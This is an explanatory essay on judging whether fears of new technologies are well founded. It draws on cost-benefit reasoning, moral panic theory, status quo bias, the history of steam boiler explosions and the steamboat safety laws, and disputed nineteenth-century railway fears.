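# Telling real dangers of new technologies from false alarms, and what past cases teach

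## What makes a worry about a new technology well founded

People have warned of harm from new technologies including steam boilers, railways, power looms, leaded petrol, atomic bombs, gene splicing, comic books and artificial intelligence. Some of these warnings proved right, some proved unfounded, and others are hard to judge because people took precautions and no disaster followed. Telling real dangers from imagined ones requires engineering and statistics, and also an understanding of how people come to be afraid, which sociologists and psychologists study.

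A hypothetical port city plans to store hydrogen fuel for its ships in large steel tanks beside the ferry terminal. At a public meeting, a retired welder warns that the hydrogen will seep into the steel and make it brittle, that a tank will crack, and that the gas will explode among the passengers.

To judge the welder's worry that the hydrogen tank will crack, a listener would need to know whether there is a mechanism, meaning a chain of steps by which the technology would cause the feared harm. The welder has offered one, and its first step is sound, because hydrogen does make some steels brittle. A metallurgist can check whether it would make this steel brittle enough, at this pressure, to crack a wall of this thickness. The listener would also want to know how many similar tanks there are elsewhere, how long they have stood, and how many have cracked, as well as how large the loss would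 be, how much it would cost to prevent, and whether the prevention works. It would help much less to learn that the welder dislikes the mayor or that he also spoke against the last ferry terminal.

### Being justified and being right

A worry about a new technology is a well-founded concern if a plausible mechanism or some evidence of harm supports it at the time, whatever happens afterwards. A worry without such support is an unsubstantiated concern, even if it proves right. People often confuse whether a warning had good grounds with whether it came true. If a welder warns that a tank could explode, for example, whether he has good grounds is a separate question from whether the tank later explodes. A warning is a true warning if later evidence shows the harm to be real, and a false alarm if later evidence shows it to be absent or negligible.

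| | True warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded concern | Engineers warn that high-pressure steam boilers can burst, after several have burst and killed people. | Physicists planning the first atomic bombs ask whether one could ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations indicate that it could not. |
| Unsubstantiated concern | An invented case: a radio caller warns against a new medicine because its name has thirteen letters. The medicine later proves to damage the liver. | A story spreads in the 1960s that six young men took LSD, stared at the sun for hours and went blind. The story is false. |

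The radio caller deserves no credit and the physicists deserve no blame, because we should judge people who give warnings by the grounds they had. The outcome matters when we judge the technology itself.

A worry can be more or less well supported. *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* (Goode, 2008) collects many false drug stories, including the sun-gazing one, and describes a harder case, also about LSD. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that the drug damaged chromosomes, which gave ordinary newspaper readers evidence from a respectable source. Goode, a sociologist, calls the report shoddy and thinks any responsible reporter could have learned this by phoning an expert. A careful refutation appeared in 1971 but got far less attention. Whether the chromosome scare was well founded in 1967 therefore depends on how much checking one expects of the people who spread it.

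Outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose the city lines its tanks with a resistant alloy and none of them ever cracks. If bare tanks would have cracked, the welder was right, and this was an averted harm, meaning a real danger that did no damage because people acted against it. To a passenger at the ferry terminal, it looks the same as a false alarm. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what would have happened without the lining, for example from a port that left its tanks bare.

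### What each mistake costs

People can go wrong by acting on a false alarm or by ignoring a true warning. A missed warning is a true one that was available but that nobody acted on in time. A false alarm wastes the money a city spends on the precaution and reduces trust, since people who have run from nothing twice may not run a third time. A missed warning lets the harm happen, such as an explosion. There is no reason to expect the two losses to be similar in size, and they often fall on different people. For example, a fuel company pays for a lining that prevents an explosion, but passengers are the ones hurt if it isn't installed.

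A simple rule brings the costs together. Call the cost of the precaution C, the loss it would prevent L, and the probability of that loss p. Assume for now that the precaution works fully. Doing nothing then costs p × L on average, and taking the precaution costs C for certain. The precaution pays when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

If lining the tanks costs 10 million dollars and an explosion would cost 1 billion, C/L is 0.01, so the city should line the tanks if the chance of an explosion is above 1%. Even a councillor who is 97% sure that the welder is wrong should vote for the lining, because a 3% chance of losing 1 billion dollars is an average loss of 30 million, three times the cost of the lining.

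If a hundred ports in the same position each faced a 2% chance of an explosion and all paid for the precaution, they would spend 1 billion dollars in total. On average, they would prevent two explosions that would have cost 2 billion. The other ninety-eight ports would have had no explosion anyway, but the hundred together would still be 1 billion dollars better off. So even if few past warnings proved true, every one of the precautions may still have been worth its price.

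The rule's threshold doubles to 2% if the lining would stop only half of the explosions. C has to include everything the city gives up. A ban on hydrogen might cost 400 million dollars in lost trade, so it would need a probability above 40%, and a warning that justifies a lining may not justify a ban. The rule also counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe as no worse than a dollar spent on alloy, but a city that the explosion would bankrupt has reason to pay for the lining at a lower probability.

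A worse problem arises when L is enormous. Anyone can describe a catastrophe so large that C/L is almost zero, and then even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify any expense. The only defence is to be strict about p, and to give it a number only when there is a mechanism that someone can check or a record of similar cases.

### Moral panic

Sceptics about technological fear often say that people's sense of p comes from a disreputable source, such as the excitement of a crowd. Sociologists call one version of this a moral panic, which is a burst of public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence, about a group or thing seen as a threat to society's values. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, made the term famous with a study of the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose seaside disturbances alarmed Britain in the 1960s. He describes how a condition, an episode or a group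 of people comes to seem "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses, and eventually it fades from view or gets worse.

In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen gives an example involving a technology. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. The trial judge said he suspected that violent videos might be part of the explanation. People soon came to believe that the last video one boy's father had rented was the horror film *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies of the film. Four months later a senior police inspector disclosed that officers had checked the family homes and the rental lists, and that nobody there had viewed *Child's Play* or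 anything like it.

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for recognising such an episode, which Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarises:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: the supposed culprits become "folk devils", Cohen's phrase for figures who remind a society what it should not be.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
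- Disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and can die down as fast.

Garland thinks the list leaves out two essential parts of Cohen's idea, the moral soul-searching and the feeling that the case is a symptom of some wider decline. By either definition, the welder has not started a moral panic, even if he is wrong and the whole city believes him, because his story has no folk devil and no cherished way of life at stake. Cohen likewise did not count the British alarm over "mad cow" disease as a *moral* panic, because the argument was mainly technical. The concept fits fears about what young people watch or swallow much better than fears that something will burst.

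Disproportionality matters most, and critics have attacked it. We can't say that a reaction is too big unless we already know how big the danger is. Simon Watney, who wrote about the public reaction to AIDS in the 1980s, argued (in Garland's retelling) that sociologists who find a reaction excessive are only comparing it with their own view of the world. This is a serious objection for a new technology, because the size of the danger is what the two sides disagree about.

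Defenders have answered it in a few ways. Cohen argues that simple arithmetic can be enough. If the records show about 200 bogus asylum seekers a year, then talk of a country "flooded" with them is out of proportion. Goode compares one hazard with another. Alcohol in pregnancy irrefutably harms the fetus but for a long time caused little outrage, while the "crack baby" syndrome, which turned out to be false, caused a great deal. To make this comparison, we need to know only which danger is greater, not how large either one is. Goode also lists signs that a panic may be under way: untrue atrocity stories, rare outcomes presented as typical, words like "plague" and "scourge", and a general failure to check the facts.

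The arithmetic and the comparison seem right to use wherever records exist. The clues are less reliable for a danger with no record yet, because they concern how people talk, and people also talk wildly about real dangers. Specialists seem aware of this. The American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met the usual criteria for a moral panic, yet when a journalist interviewed several scholars of the subject six months later, they were careful not to call it one. Garland attributes this mostly to tact after so many deaths, but partly to the fact that nobody then knew how likely further attacks were. He also points out that Cohen later studied the opposite failure, denial, in which people insist that nothing happened, that it was not what it looked like, or that it was not so bad.

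### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The other disreputable source of fear is plain dislike of change. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) demonstrated it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* with questionnaires that 486 students filled in. In one question, the students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance came as cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that switching would cost almost nothing.

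When none of the four options was the existing investment, 32% of the students chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was already in something else. Some of these groups were small (the 47% is nine of nineteen students), but most of the options in the study followed the same pattern. A replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the original scenarios in two experiments, each with a little over 300 Americans, and found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios.

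These experiments measured choices, and a choice is not a belief about danger, so it takes a further step to get from inheritances to fear of technology. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, took that step for one technology, the genetic enhancement of human intelligence. They suspected that many objections to it were status quo bias in disguise, and they devised a procedure for finding out:

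1. Someone holds that increasing a certain quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether *decreasing* the same quantity would be good.
3. If the person thinks that would be bad as well, they must believe that the present level is a local optimum, better than the levels just above it and just below it.
4. Ask them why it should be.
5. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

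A quantity such as average intelligence could take a wide range of values, few of which are local optima. It would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them, so anyone who believes it is should explain why. Bostrom and Ord apply this reasoning to a 2004 report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer human lives but added that it would not want shorter ones either. They complain that the council noticed the puzzle but did not pursue it.

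The test does not show that preferring the status quo is always a mistake, because there is often a good explanation for the preference. The existing state may be well adapted, so that a change in either direction makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the ratio of heart size to body size, which natural selection has had a long time to get right. Trial and error can do the same for human arrangements. Boiler plates burst if they are too thin and waste money if they are too thick, so an engineer who wants to keep the usual thickness after decades of explosions is not biased. Switching can also be expensive even when the new state would be better, as with the United States and the metric system. And if the possible gains from a change are small and the possible losses very large, it may be prudent to stay put. This last reason resembles the C/L rule, but Bostrom and Ord add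 that uncertainty alone does not favour either choice, because the surprises may be good ones.

They think evolutionary adaptation is a poor reason to keep our present level of intelligence, since people no longer live as their ancestors did and evolution did not select for happiness. They answer the remaining objections with a "double reversal". In this thought experiment, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly dull everyone's mind, but a safe gene therapy can permanently make up the loss. Most people would take the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to clear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Refusing to add it means judging the enhanced state better than the duller one, even after counting the risks and the costs of change.

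The reversal test is hard to apply to most of the technologies people have feared, because it needs a quantity that can be raised or lowered, such as intelligence or lifespan. A plan to put hydrogen tanks beside a ferry terminal has no obvious opposite. The philosopher Clarke (2016) also argues, on other grounds, that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord supposed, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

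### Where a fear comes from

Suppose the sceptics are right that the welder has hated every change to the harbour for forty years, as his father did, and would have found something wrong with the tanks whatever they held. His bias has no effect on whether the steel can safely hold hydrogen. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating an account of how someone came by a belief as a refutation of it. Both sides can commit this fallacy. Bostrom and Ord note that people accused of a bias against the new can always accuse their opponents of a bias in its favour. Trading these accusations would not settle whether the tanks are safe.

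The origin of a fear does matter when the person would have objected no matter what. If that is true of the welder, his objection is no evidence of danger, and a listener who raised p merely because he seemed worried should reverse the increase. Sometimes no other evidence remains, as with the tale about *Child's Play 3*. It had no support apart from the newspapers that repeated it, and once the police had checked the rental lists there was no reason left to believe it. The welder's case is different because he gave a mechanism, which a metallurgist can test without knowing who he is.

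A worry that resembles past false alarms can still be well founded. Philip Jenkins, a scholar, had spent a decade arguing that one social menace after another was exaggerated. According to Garland, Jenkins then set out to write a book debunking the alarm about child pornography on the internet, which he believed to be rare there. He found a great deal of it and ended up trying to raise the alarm himself.

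Suppose the port's own engineers had put the chance of an explosion at 2% before the meeting. If the welder is then exposed as a crank, the councillors should go back to that estimate, at which the lining is still worth buying.

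## Steam boiler explosions, 1800 to 1860

The welder's fear of the hydrogen tank closely resembles earlier fears of the steam boiler, another metal vessel that holds gas under pressure. Around 1800 most steam engines worked at low pressure. In the engines that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold, steam filled a cylinder and then passed into a cold condenser, where it turned back into water and left a near vacuum. The piston moved mainly because this near vacuum on one side put up almost no resistance to the pressure on the other, so the boiler had to supply steam at only two or three pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure.

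A high-pressure engine does not need the vacuum. Its boiler supplies steam at, say, 45 psi, which pushes the piston directly and then escapes into the air. The force on a piston is the pressure multiplied by the piston's area, so higher pressure allows a smaller cylinder. The history essay *High-Pressure, Part I* gives the example of a 24-horsepower high-pressure engine that weighed half a ton, a quarter of the weight of a Boulton and Watt engine of the same power. But the boiler had to withstand far more force. The steam in a round boiler six feet across pushes the two halves apart with a force of about 9 tons at 5 psi and about 80 tons at 45 psi.

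### Watt's case against strong steam

Watt considered using high-pressure steam, then called "strong steam", as early as 1769, when he told a friend that he meant to run some engines "by the force of steam only". He never built such an engine, and he opposed the idea until he died in 1819. His worry about safety was well founded. Older steam pumps built to Thomas Savery's design were notorious for exploding, and no boiler material was ideal. Cast iron was brittle, and although wrought iron was tougher, it came in small plates, and the riveted joints between them leaked.

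Watt also had a business to protect. In 1802 Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, patented a high-pressure engine that soon began to take customers from Boulton and Watt. Much of the evidence about their quarrel comes from Francis Trevithick's *Life of Richard Trevithick* (1872). Francis was Richard's son and took his side, but he printed many of his father's letters. According to one of them, Boulton and Watt wrote to a Welsh gentleman who was about to put up some of Trevithick's engines. They told him that they had long known about high-pressure steam, but that "the risk was too great to be left to careless enginemen". In the same letter they said that Watt had invented it anyway and that Trevithick's patent was worthless.

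In 1804, according to Trevithick, Watt's firm "strained every nerve" to get a Bill through Parliament that would stop his engines as a danger to the public. Samuel Homfray, an ironmaster who was backing Trevithick, went to London to oppose it, and the authorities ordered two engineers to inspect the engines instead. Other opponents had their own motives. Carpenters and smiths at Stourbridge, for example, disliked an engine that needed so little of their work. Watt's motives had no bearing on how strong the boilers were, and one boiler had already burst through an engineman's carelessness by the time the Bill was proposed.

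### The Greenwich explosion of 1803

The boiler of a Trevithick engine pumping water at Greenwich burst, killing three people on the spot and fatally injuring a fourth. Trevithick inspected the wreckage and described it in a letter of 1 October 1803 to Davies Giddy, a mathematician who often advised him. The boy in charge of the engine had gone off to catch eels and left a labourer to mind it. A spanner was holding down the lever of the safety valve, which should have let steam out when the pressure rose too high. The labourer noticed that the engine was running faster than usual and stopped it, but he left the spanner in place. Steam could then no longer escape through either the engine or the valve, and the boiler burst shortly afterwards.

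The boiler was a cast-iron ball six feet across and about an inch thick. One piece weighing about 5 hundredweight (250 kilograms) flew more than 125 yards. Trevithick said the fire had heated the boiler red hot the Sunday before and burnt its joints, so the iron may already have been damaged.

He planned to fit two safety valves in future, in case one failed. He would also add a mercury gauge, so that if a valve stuck, the steam would blow out the mercury and escape through the hole. And he would never again let the fire touch cast iron. He did not doubt the engine, and he reported that nobody had stopped using one because of the accident. But he asked Giddy to work out what pressure would burst such a boiler, and at the end of the letter he asked, "Is it possible that this engine might be burst by gas?" He had designed the engine and knew about the spanner, but he was still not sure that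 steam pressure alone explained what he had seen.

In 1817, after a boiler burst on a steamboat at Norwich, a committee of the House of Commons heard evidence from engineers. Partington summarises it in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (1822). Bryan Donkin would not choose to use a high-pressure engine, and Timothy Bramah thought no safeguard could make one safe on a boat. John Taylor disagreed, because he thought a careless engineman could blow up a low-pressure engine just as easily. He cited one of Watt's type that had exploded in France and killed several people.

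Taylor also told the committee how much efficiency a ban would sacrifice. For each bushel of coal, the average engine in the Cornish mines raised about 20 million pounds of water by one foot, while the best-managed high-pressure engines raised 43 to 45 million. The safeguards that the witnesses suggested would cost much less than the extra coal. Bramah wanted a second safety valve, locked to stop the engineman from tampering with it. Taylor wanted a mercury gauge and a lead plug in the bottom of the boiler. If the water ran low, the plug would melt and the escaping steam would put out the fire. Several witnesses preferred wrought iron to cast iron because it usually tore open when it failed, whereas cast iron burst like a shell.

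### High pressure on the western rivers

Steamboats on the eastern rivers of the United States mostly used engines of Watt's type, at 4 to 8 psi (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). The Mississippi and the Ohio were shallow and fast, so boats there needed light, powerful engines. These ran at 50 to 125 psi at first, and some ran at more than 200 by the mid-1850s. Oliver Evans, the Philadelphia engineer who developed the American high-pressure engine, wrote that boilers could be made strong enough "to work with perfect safety". He sold these engines, so he had as much of an interest in the question as Watt did. The only steamboat his family built exploded, killing eleven people.

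The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The economist David Denault later counted 2,221 deaths over roughly the same period. Two disasters particularly influenced Congress. According to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology, a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst on 24 February 1830 as it was about to leave Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the rivers, blew up near Cincinnati.

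Nobody knows how many people died in the explosion on the steamboat *Moselle*. Historians have put the deaths at 81 and 151, while Invention & Technology estimates that there were more than 300 passengers and that 117 people survived. In *Blood and Steam*, White (2019) writes that the captain wanted to defend the boat's reputation for speed, that onlookers thought the steam unusually high, and that one man got off in protest before it left. White took the story from an 1856 directory of steamboat disasters that cites no sources and that he considers slightly sensational, so it is weak evidence that the man heeded a warning in time.

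### What people thought made boilers burst

Rivermen knew that most boiler explosions happened at or near a landing and that low water in the boiler was somehow involved, but they did not know why. One popular theory was that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside an overheated boiler and the hydrogen then exploded. Trevithick had asked Giddy about a similar idea. Another theory was that fresh water entering a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Many western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion, and some people blamed electricity.

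After the *Helen McGregor* disaster, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Historians often call this payment the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the experiments from 1831 to 1836. His team built a small glass boiler, to watch the water, and a larger iron one. When they injected water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. The cold water took heat from the steam as it warmed up and evaporated. They also showed that water did not break down into an explosive mixture of gases inside a boiler.

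To test the belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could make a boiler explode, investigators took boilers to a quarry outside Philadelphia and raised the pressure gradually. The boilers still exploded. The investigators also tested the metal plugs that French law required on steamboats, which were supposed to melt and give warning if a boiler overheated. They found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, making the plug less reliable. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

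Steamboat boilers often burst at landings because the pumps that supplied them with water ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fire going to save time, and the water boiled away. Bernhardt notes that normally only about an inch of water covered the flues, the pipes that carried hot gases through the boiler. A flue left uncovered could become red hot and weak enough to collapse. Boatbuilders eventually solved this with a separate pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", that worked while the boat stood still.

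The fear of boilers was therefore well founded, even though many of the explanations were wrong. Anyone could see from the record of explosions that boilers were dangerous, but knowing why they burst was important when choosing a precaution. An engineer who thought that only sudden jumps in pressure were dangerous might watch it rise slowly without concern, and one who believed in the flash of steam might hesitate to pump in water. The Franklin Institute's report could have corrected both beliefs, but the Institute printed only 500 copies, apart from the version in its journal, and few rivermen knew of it. Many more had the chance to learn of the findings in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

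### Total deaths and risk per mile

Steamboat disasters were "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 steamboat law, as a correspondent of *Scientific American* later recalled, but the number of people travelling was increasing too. To find out whether travel on the western rivers was becoming more dangerous, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined Denault's list of explosions and deaths there with an estimate of person-miles, the total distance travelled by all passengers and crew. Denault had compiled his list from ship directories as well as the newspaper accounts and government reports that earlier historians used.

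In 1825 people travelled 50.3 million person-miles on the western rivers, and there were 0.596 deaths from explosions per million. In 1852 they travelled 2,035.5 million, with 0.117 deaths per million. The total number of deaths in each year is the distance multiplied by the rate:

- 1825: 50.3 × 0.596 ≈ 30 deaths
- 1852: 2,035.5 × 0.117 ≈ 238 deaths

Explosions killed about eight times as many people in 1852, but travel had grown forty-fold, so the average chance of dying in an explosion on a 1,000-mile journey fell from about 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 8,500.

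A passenger deciding whether to board needs the risk per mile. A Congress deciding whether to pay for inspectors needs the total, because that is the loss inspection might reduce (L in the rule from the previous section). Crew members would want to know their risk per year. Even at the 1852 rate, someone who worked on the boats and covered 20,000 miles a year would have had about a 1 in 430 annual chance of dying in an explosion, and the crew often stood closest to the boilers.

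Single years can mislead, because one large disaster changes the rate greatly. 1825 was a bad year, but in 1827 the rate was only 0.041, lower than in 1852. Adding up the yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues over longer periods gives steadier rates. The table leaves out 1830 because the mileage printed for that year repeats the 1828 figures and does not fit the death rate.

| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
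|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 1831–38 | 2,991 | 63 | 735 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 1839–52 | 16,871 | 151 | 1,557 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1853–60 | 20,752 | 47 | 578 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Steamboat explosions became rarer per mile in every period, but deaths per mile did not fall at first because boats were becoming larger and more crowded. The average explosion killed about five people in the late 1820s and nearly twelve in the years up to 1838. People in 1838 therefore had some reason to think that their own risk of dying on a steamboat was not falling, even though boilers had become less likely to explode.

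The same distinction between totals and rates matters for Watt's claim that high pressure was the more dangerous design. Langlois and colleagues think this is not obviously true. They cite a congressional report of 1832, by which time explosions of low-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. But these are totals, and comparing the risks would require the miles travelled with each kind of boiler. The argument that high pressure was more dangerous also relies on totals. In the three decades after 1816, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and only 45 in the rest of the country, but western boats also had more difficult rivers and a shortage of trained engineers. High-pressure boilers did kill people, as Watt had feared, but these figures are not enough to tell whether they killed more people per mile than low-pressure ones.

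### Whether the laws helped

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded. The law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Inspectors were paid only the $5 the owner gave them for each visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

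The act of 1852 was much stricter. It set up a publicly funded federal inspection service whose inspectors could license engineers and order repairs. Every boiler had to pass a yearly test in which inspectors filled it with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler can fail this test without exploding. The act also required an adequate water supply, iron plates stamped to show their quality, and a safety valve in a locked case.

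In 1966 the historian John G. Burke described these laws as rescuing a failing system. In his account, public outcry and the work of scientists and engineers gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the system was failing. They point out that explosions per mile were falling long before any federal law, and they attribute the decline to better machinery and changes in how people owned and managed the boats.

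They then tested whether each law made the rate fall faster. They fitted a trend to the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles from 1825 to 1860, allowing for the age of the boats and how crowded they were, and checked whether the rate dropped below the trend after each act. They found no significant drop after the 1838 act. After the 1852 act, the logarithm fell by 1.049 relative to the trend, so the explosion rate was about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). For deaths, the reduction was about 83%.

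The table shows a similar pattern. Between the midpoints of successive periods, the explosion rate fell by about 7.5% a year both before and after the 1838 act, and then by about 12% a year over the interval that included the 1852 act.

Langlois and colleagues also projected the trend from before the 1852 act forward to 1860. For 1853, the projected rate was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, while the actual rate was 0.0022. For 1860, the projected rate was 0.0037 and the actual rate was again 0.0022. Multiplying the projected rates by the miles travelled gives about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that happened. At twelve deaths per explosion, that is a difference of about a thousand lives. If the projection is right, these deaths were averted, and we can estimate their number only because records cover decades before the law.

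Other changes may explain part of the drop after the 1852 act. The doctor pump, better water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends all came into wide use shortly before 1852, and the Commissioner of Patents had just published the Franklin Institute's findings. The researchers tested for this by treating 1848 or 1850 as the year of the change. They found no significant drop in either case, which supports attributing most of the effect to the law. But they had only eight years of data after the act, and they accept that something else could have contributed. Bernhardt reports that Denault's own 1993 thesis was more sceptical, concluding that nobody could show that inspection had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. The later statistical work is better evidence than Bernhardt's summary of the thesis, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

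Not every precaution under the new regime worked. In the mid-1850s the Treasury had a device called the Evans safety guard installed on hundreds of boats. A metal alloy in it would melt and set off a warning if the boiler overheated. Scientists supported the device, but engineers found it unreliable and called it a "humbug". Inspectors had quietly dropped it by the early 1860s. Langlois and colleagues attribute most of the improvement after 1852 to the water-pressure tests. They also suspect that government-funded research did more for safety than the government's rules did, so they are not simply arguing for leaving steamboat owners alone.

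Fear was a large part of why the laws passed. White argues that Americans accepted regulation here because a boiler could kill anyone without warning, not because they had changed their minds about regulation in general. The danger was real and engineers already had remedies for it, though fear was not a reliable guide to how the risk was changing. After an explosion in New York harbour in 1824, a congressional committee copied recommendations from the British report of 1817, including a pressure test, a second safety valve and boilers of wrought iron or copper. Congress ran out of time to pass the accompanying bill. This was a missed warning, and boiler explosions killed about 2,400 people on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852, not counting 1830.

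## Fears about railway travel and what the record shows

High-pressure steam also made the locomotive possible, and by the 1830s trains were carrying passengers faster than a horse could gallop. Popular histories say that doctors expected passengers to go mad, that a professor expected them to suffocate, and that a school board thought railways were Satanic. Some of these stories have no known source from the period.

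| Fear | Supposed date | Earliest known source |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian doctors say that riding in a train, or watching one, causes raving madness | About 1835 | A Prussian historian's essay, more than forty years later |
| Dionysius Lardner says that passengers will suffocate | Before 1859 | None from his lifetime |
| An Ohio school board calls railways a device of Satan | 1828 | Local recollections, printed about fifty years later at the earliest |
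| A woman's uterus will fly out at 50 miles per hour | 19th century | An interview from the early 2010s |
| Trains will kill and maim people | From 1830 | Accident reports from 1830 onwards |
| A crash can disable passengers who look unhurt | 1850s and 1860s | A surgeon's lecture of 1857 |
| Express speeds harm the mind | 1850s | A magazine report of 1858 |

### The Bavarian doctors

Germany's first steam railway opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in December 1835. The story goes that shortly before, Bavaria's chief medical board advised the government to ban steam travel. The board supposedly warned that rapid motion would give passengers a brain disease called "delirium furiosum", and that even seeing a passing train could cause it. If the state insisted on allowing railways, the board said, it should at least put a six-foot fence along both sides of the track.

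Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, traced the report's references back. A 1984 German history of opposition to technology took the text from a 1979 collection of documents, which took it from a 1912 book about the first German railways. That book gives no source. The first historian to mention the report was Heinrich von Treitschke, a Prussian who was ridiculing the separatism of the southern German states. Later historians cited him or one another, mostly to show that early fears of technology come to nothing. Adolf Hitler used the story in *Mein Kampf* to sneer at experts.

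The historian Franz Feldhaus doubted the report in 1920. Several researchers then searched the Bavarian archives without finding it, and the transport archive in Nuremberg eventually decided that it had never existed. Two slightly different wordings survive, which led to a theory that both were translations of a lost Latin original. But Rolf Peter Sieferle, who wrote the 1984 history, found that doctors of the 1830s no longer wrote such opinions in Latin. A volume celebrating the railway's anniversary attributes a similar warning to a barber who practised as a "second class healer", but the source of that warning is also unclear. The rest of Joerges' article is satire, in which an imaginary sociologist argues that the failure to find the report proves that it existed.

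The failed search counts against the medical report's existence, even though archives lose things. A medical board's formal advice to its government should have left some other trace, such as a reply, and genuine Bavarian opinions on railways survive from twenty years earlier. *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“* (Deutinger, 2012) calls the medical report a legend and describes these genuine opinions. In 1815 the engineer Joseph von Baader applied for a patent on a railway system that would mainly use horses, and three members of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences assessed it. One accepted that it worked but thought it would suit only certain districts. Another found it cumbersome but worth encouraging. The third, Julius von Yelin, listed its mechanical faults and complained about the cost, which he had not been asked to assess.

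Baader got his patent, and in 1826 he demonstrated a test track about 250 metres long in a palace park. The Academy's representatives applauded but would not say whether the system could work on a large scale. Government officials concluded that railways would pay only in special cases. Bavarian experts underestimated railways, but their recorded doubts were about machinery and money.

### Dionysius Lardner's real and imaginary predictions

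Lardner, an Irish science writer who had been a professor in London, supposedly said that high-speed rail travel was impossible because passengers, "unable to breathe, would die of asphyxia". *Thursday Trivia*, a column on the car blog Hooniverse, found the quotation in a Californian newspaper, where an opponent of a modern high-speed line had used it. According to the column, there is no record of Lardner holding this opinion.

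A car blog is a weak source, but Lardner's own work supports the same conclusion. According to the University of Houston's *Railways Old and New*, his 1836 book on steam engines describes an injured statesman whose friends rushed him fifteen miles to a doctor by locomotive, at 36 miles per hour. In 1838 Lardner ran tests on a locomotive at up to 41 miles per hour. He is unlikely to have done so if he expected everyone on board to suffocate.

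Lardner seems to have predicted deaths in the Box Tunnel, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel was planning for the line from London to Bristol. The tunnel was to be 1.83 miles long and slope downwards by 1 foot in every 100. According to the usual account, Lardner told Parliament that if a train's brakes failed inside, it would reach 120 miles per hour and break up, killing the passengers. Brunel replied that Lardner had forgotten friction and air resistance.

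The slope makes it possible to check this account. A train going through the tunnel drops about 29.5 metres. Without friction or air resistance, its speed on leaving would follow from

(exit speed)² = (entry speed)² + 2 × g × drop,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. A train that started from rest would leave at about 54 miles per hour, and one that entered at 50 would leave at about 73. To leave at 120, it would have to enter at about 107, far faster than any train of the time. So forgetting friction cannot have been Lardner's only mistake, unless he had a longer slope in mind or someone changed the number in retelling the story. The worry itself was reasonable. A runaway train on a slope is a plausible mechanism for disaster, and because Lardner had offered a mechanism, Brunel could answer him with physics.

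Lardner is also famous for declaring that no steamship could cross the Atlantic. The American politician Thomas Hart Benton and a Boston farming journal both told a version of this story in 1853, and Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* replied that Lardner had never said any such thing and that three pages of his own book affirmed the opposite. But according to accounts of Brunel's career, Lardner told a meeting in 1836 that a direct voyage between New York and Liverpool was "perfectly chimerical", because a steamer would run out of coal after 2,080 miles. His book does not settle what he said at the meeting, so the question remains open.

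Brunel answered the coal argument by pointing out that bigger ships can go further. Doubling every dimension of a ship lets it hold eight times as much coal but only about quadruples the resistance it meets, so its range roughly doubles. His *Great Western* reached New York with 200 tons of coal to spare. The story does not belong in a list of false alarms about danger, because saying that a voyage is impossible is not a warning of harm.

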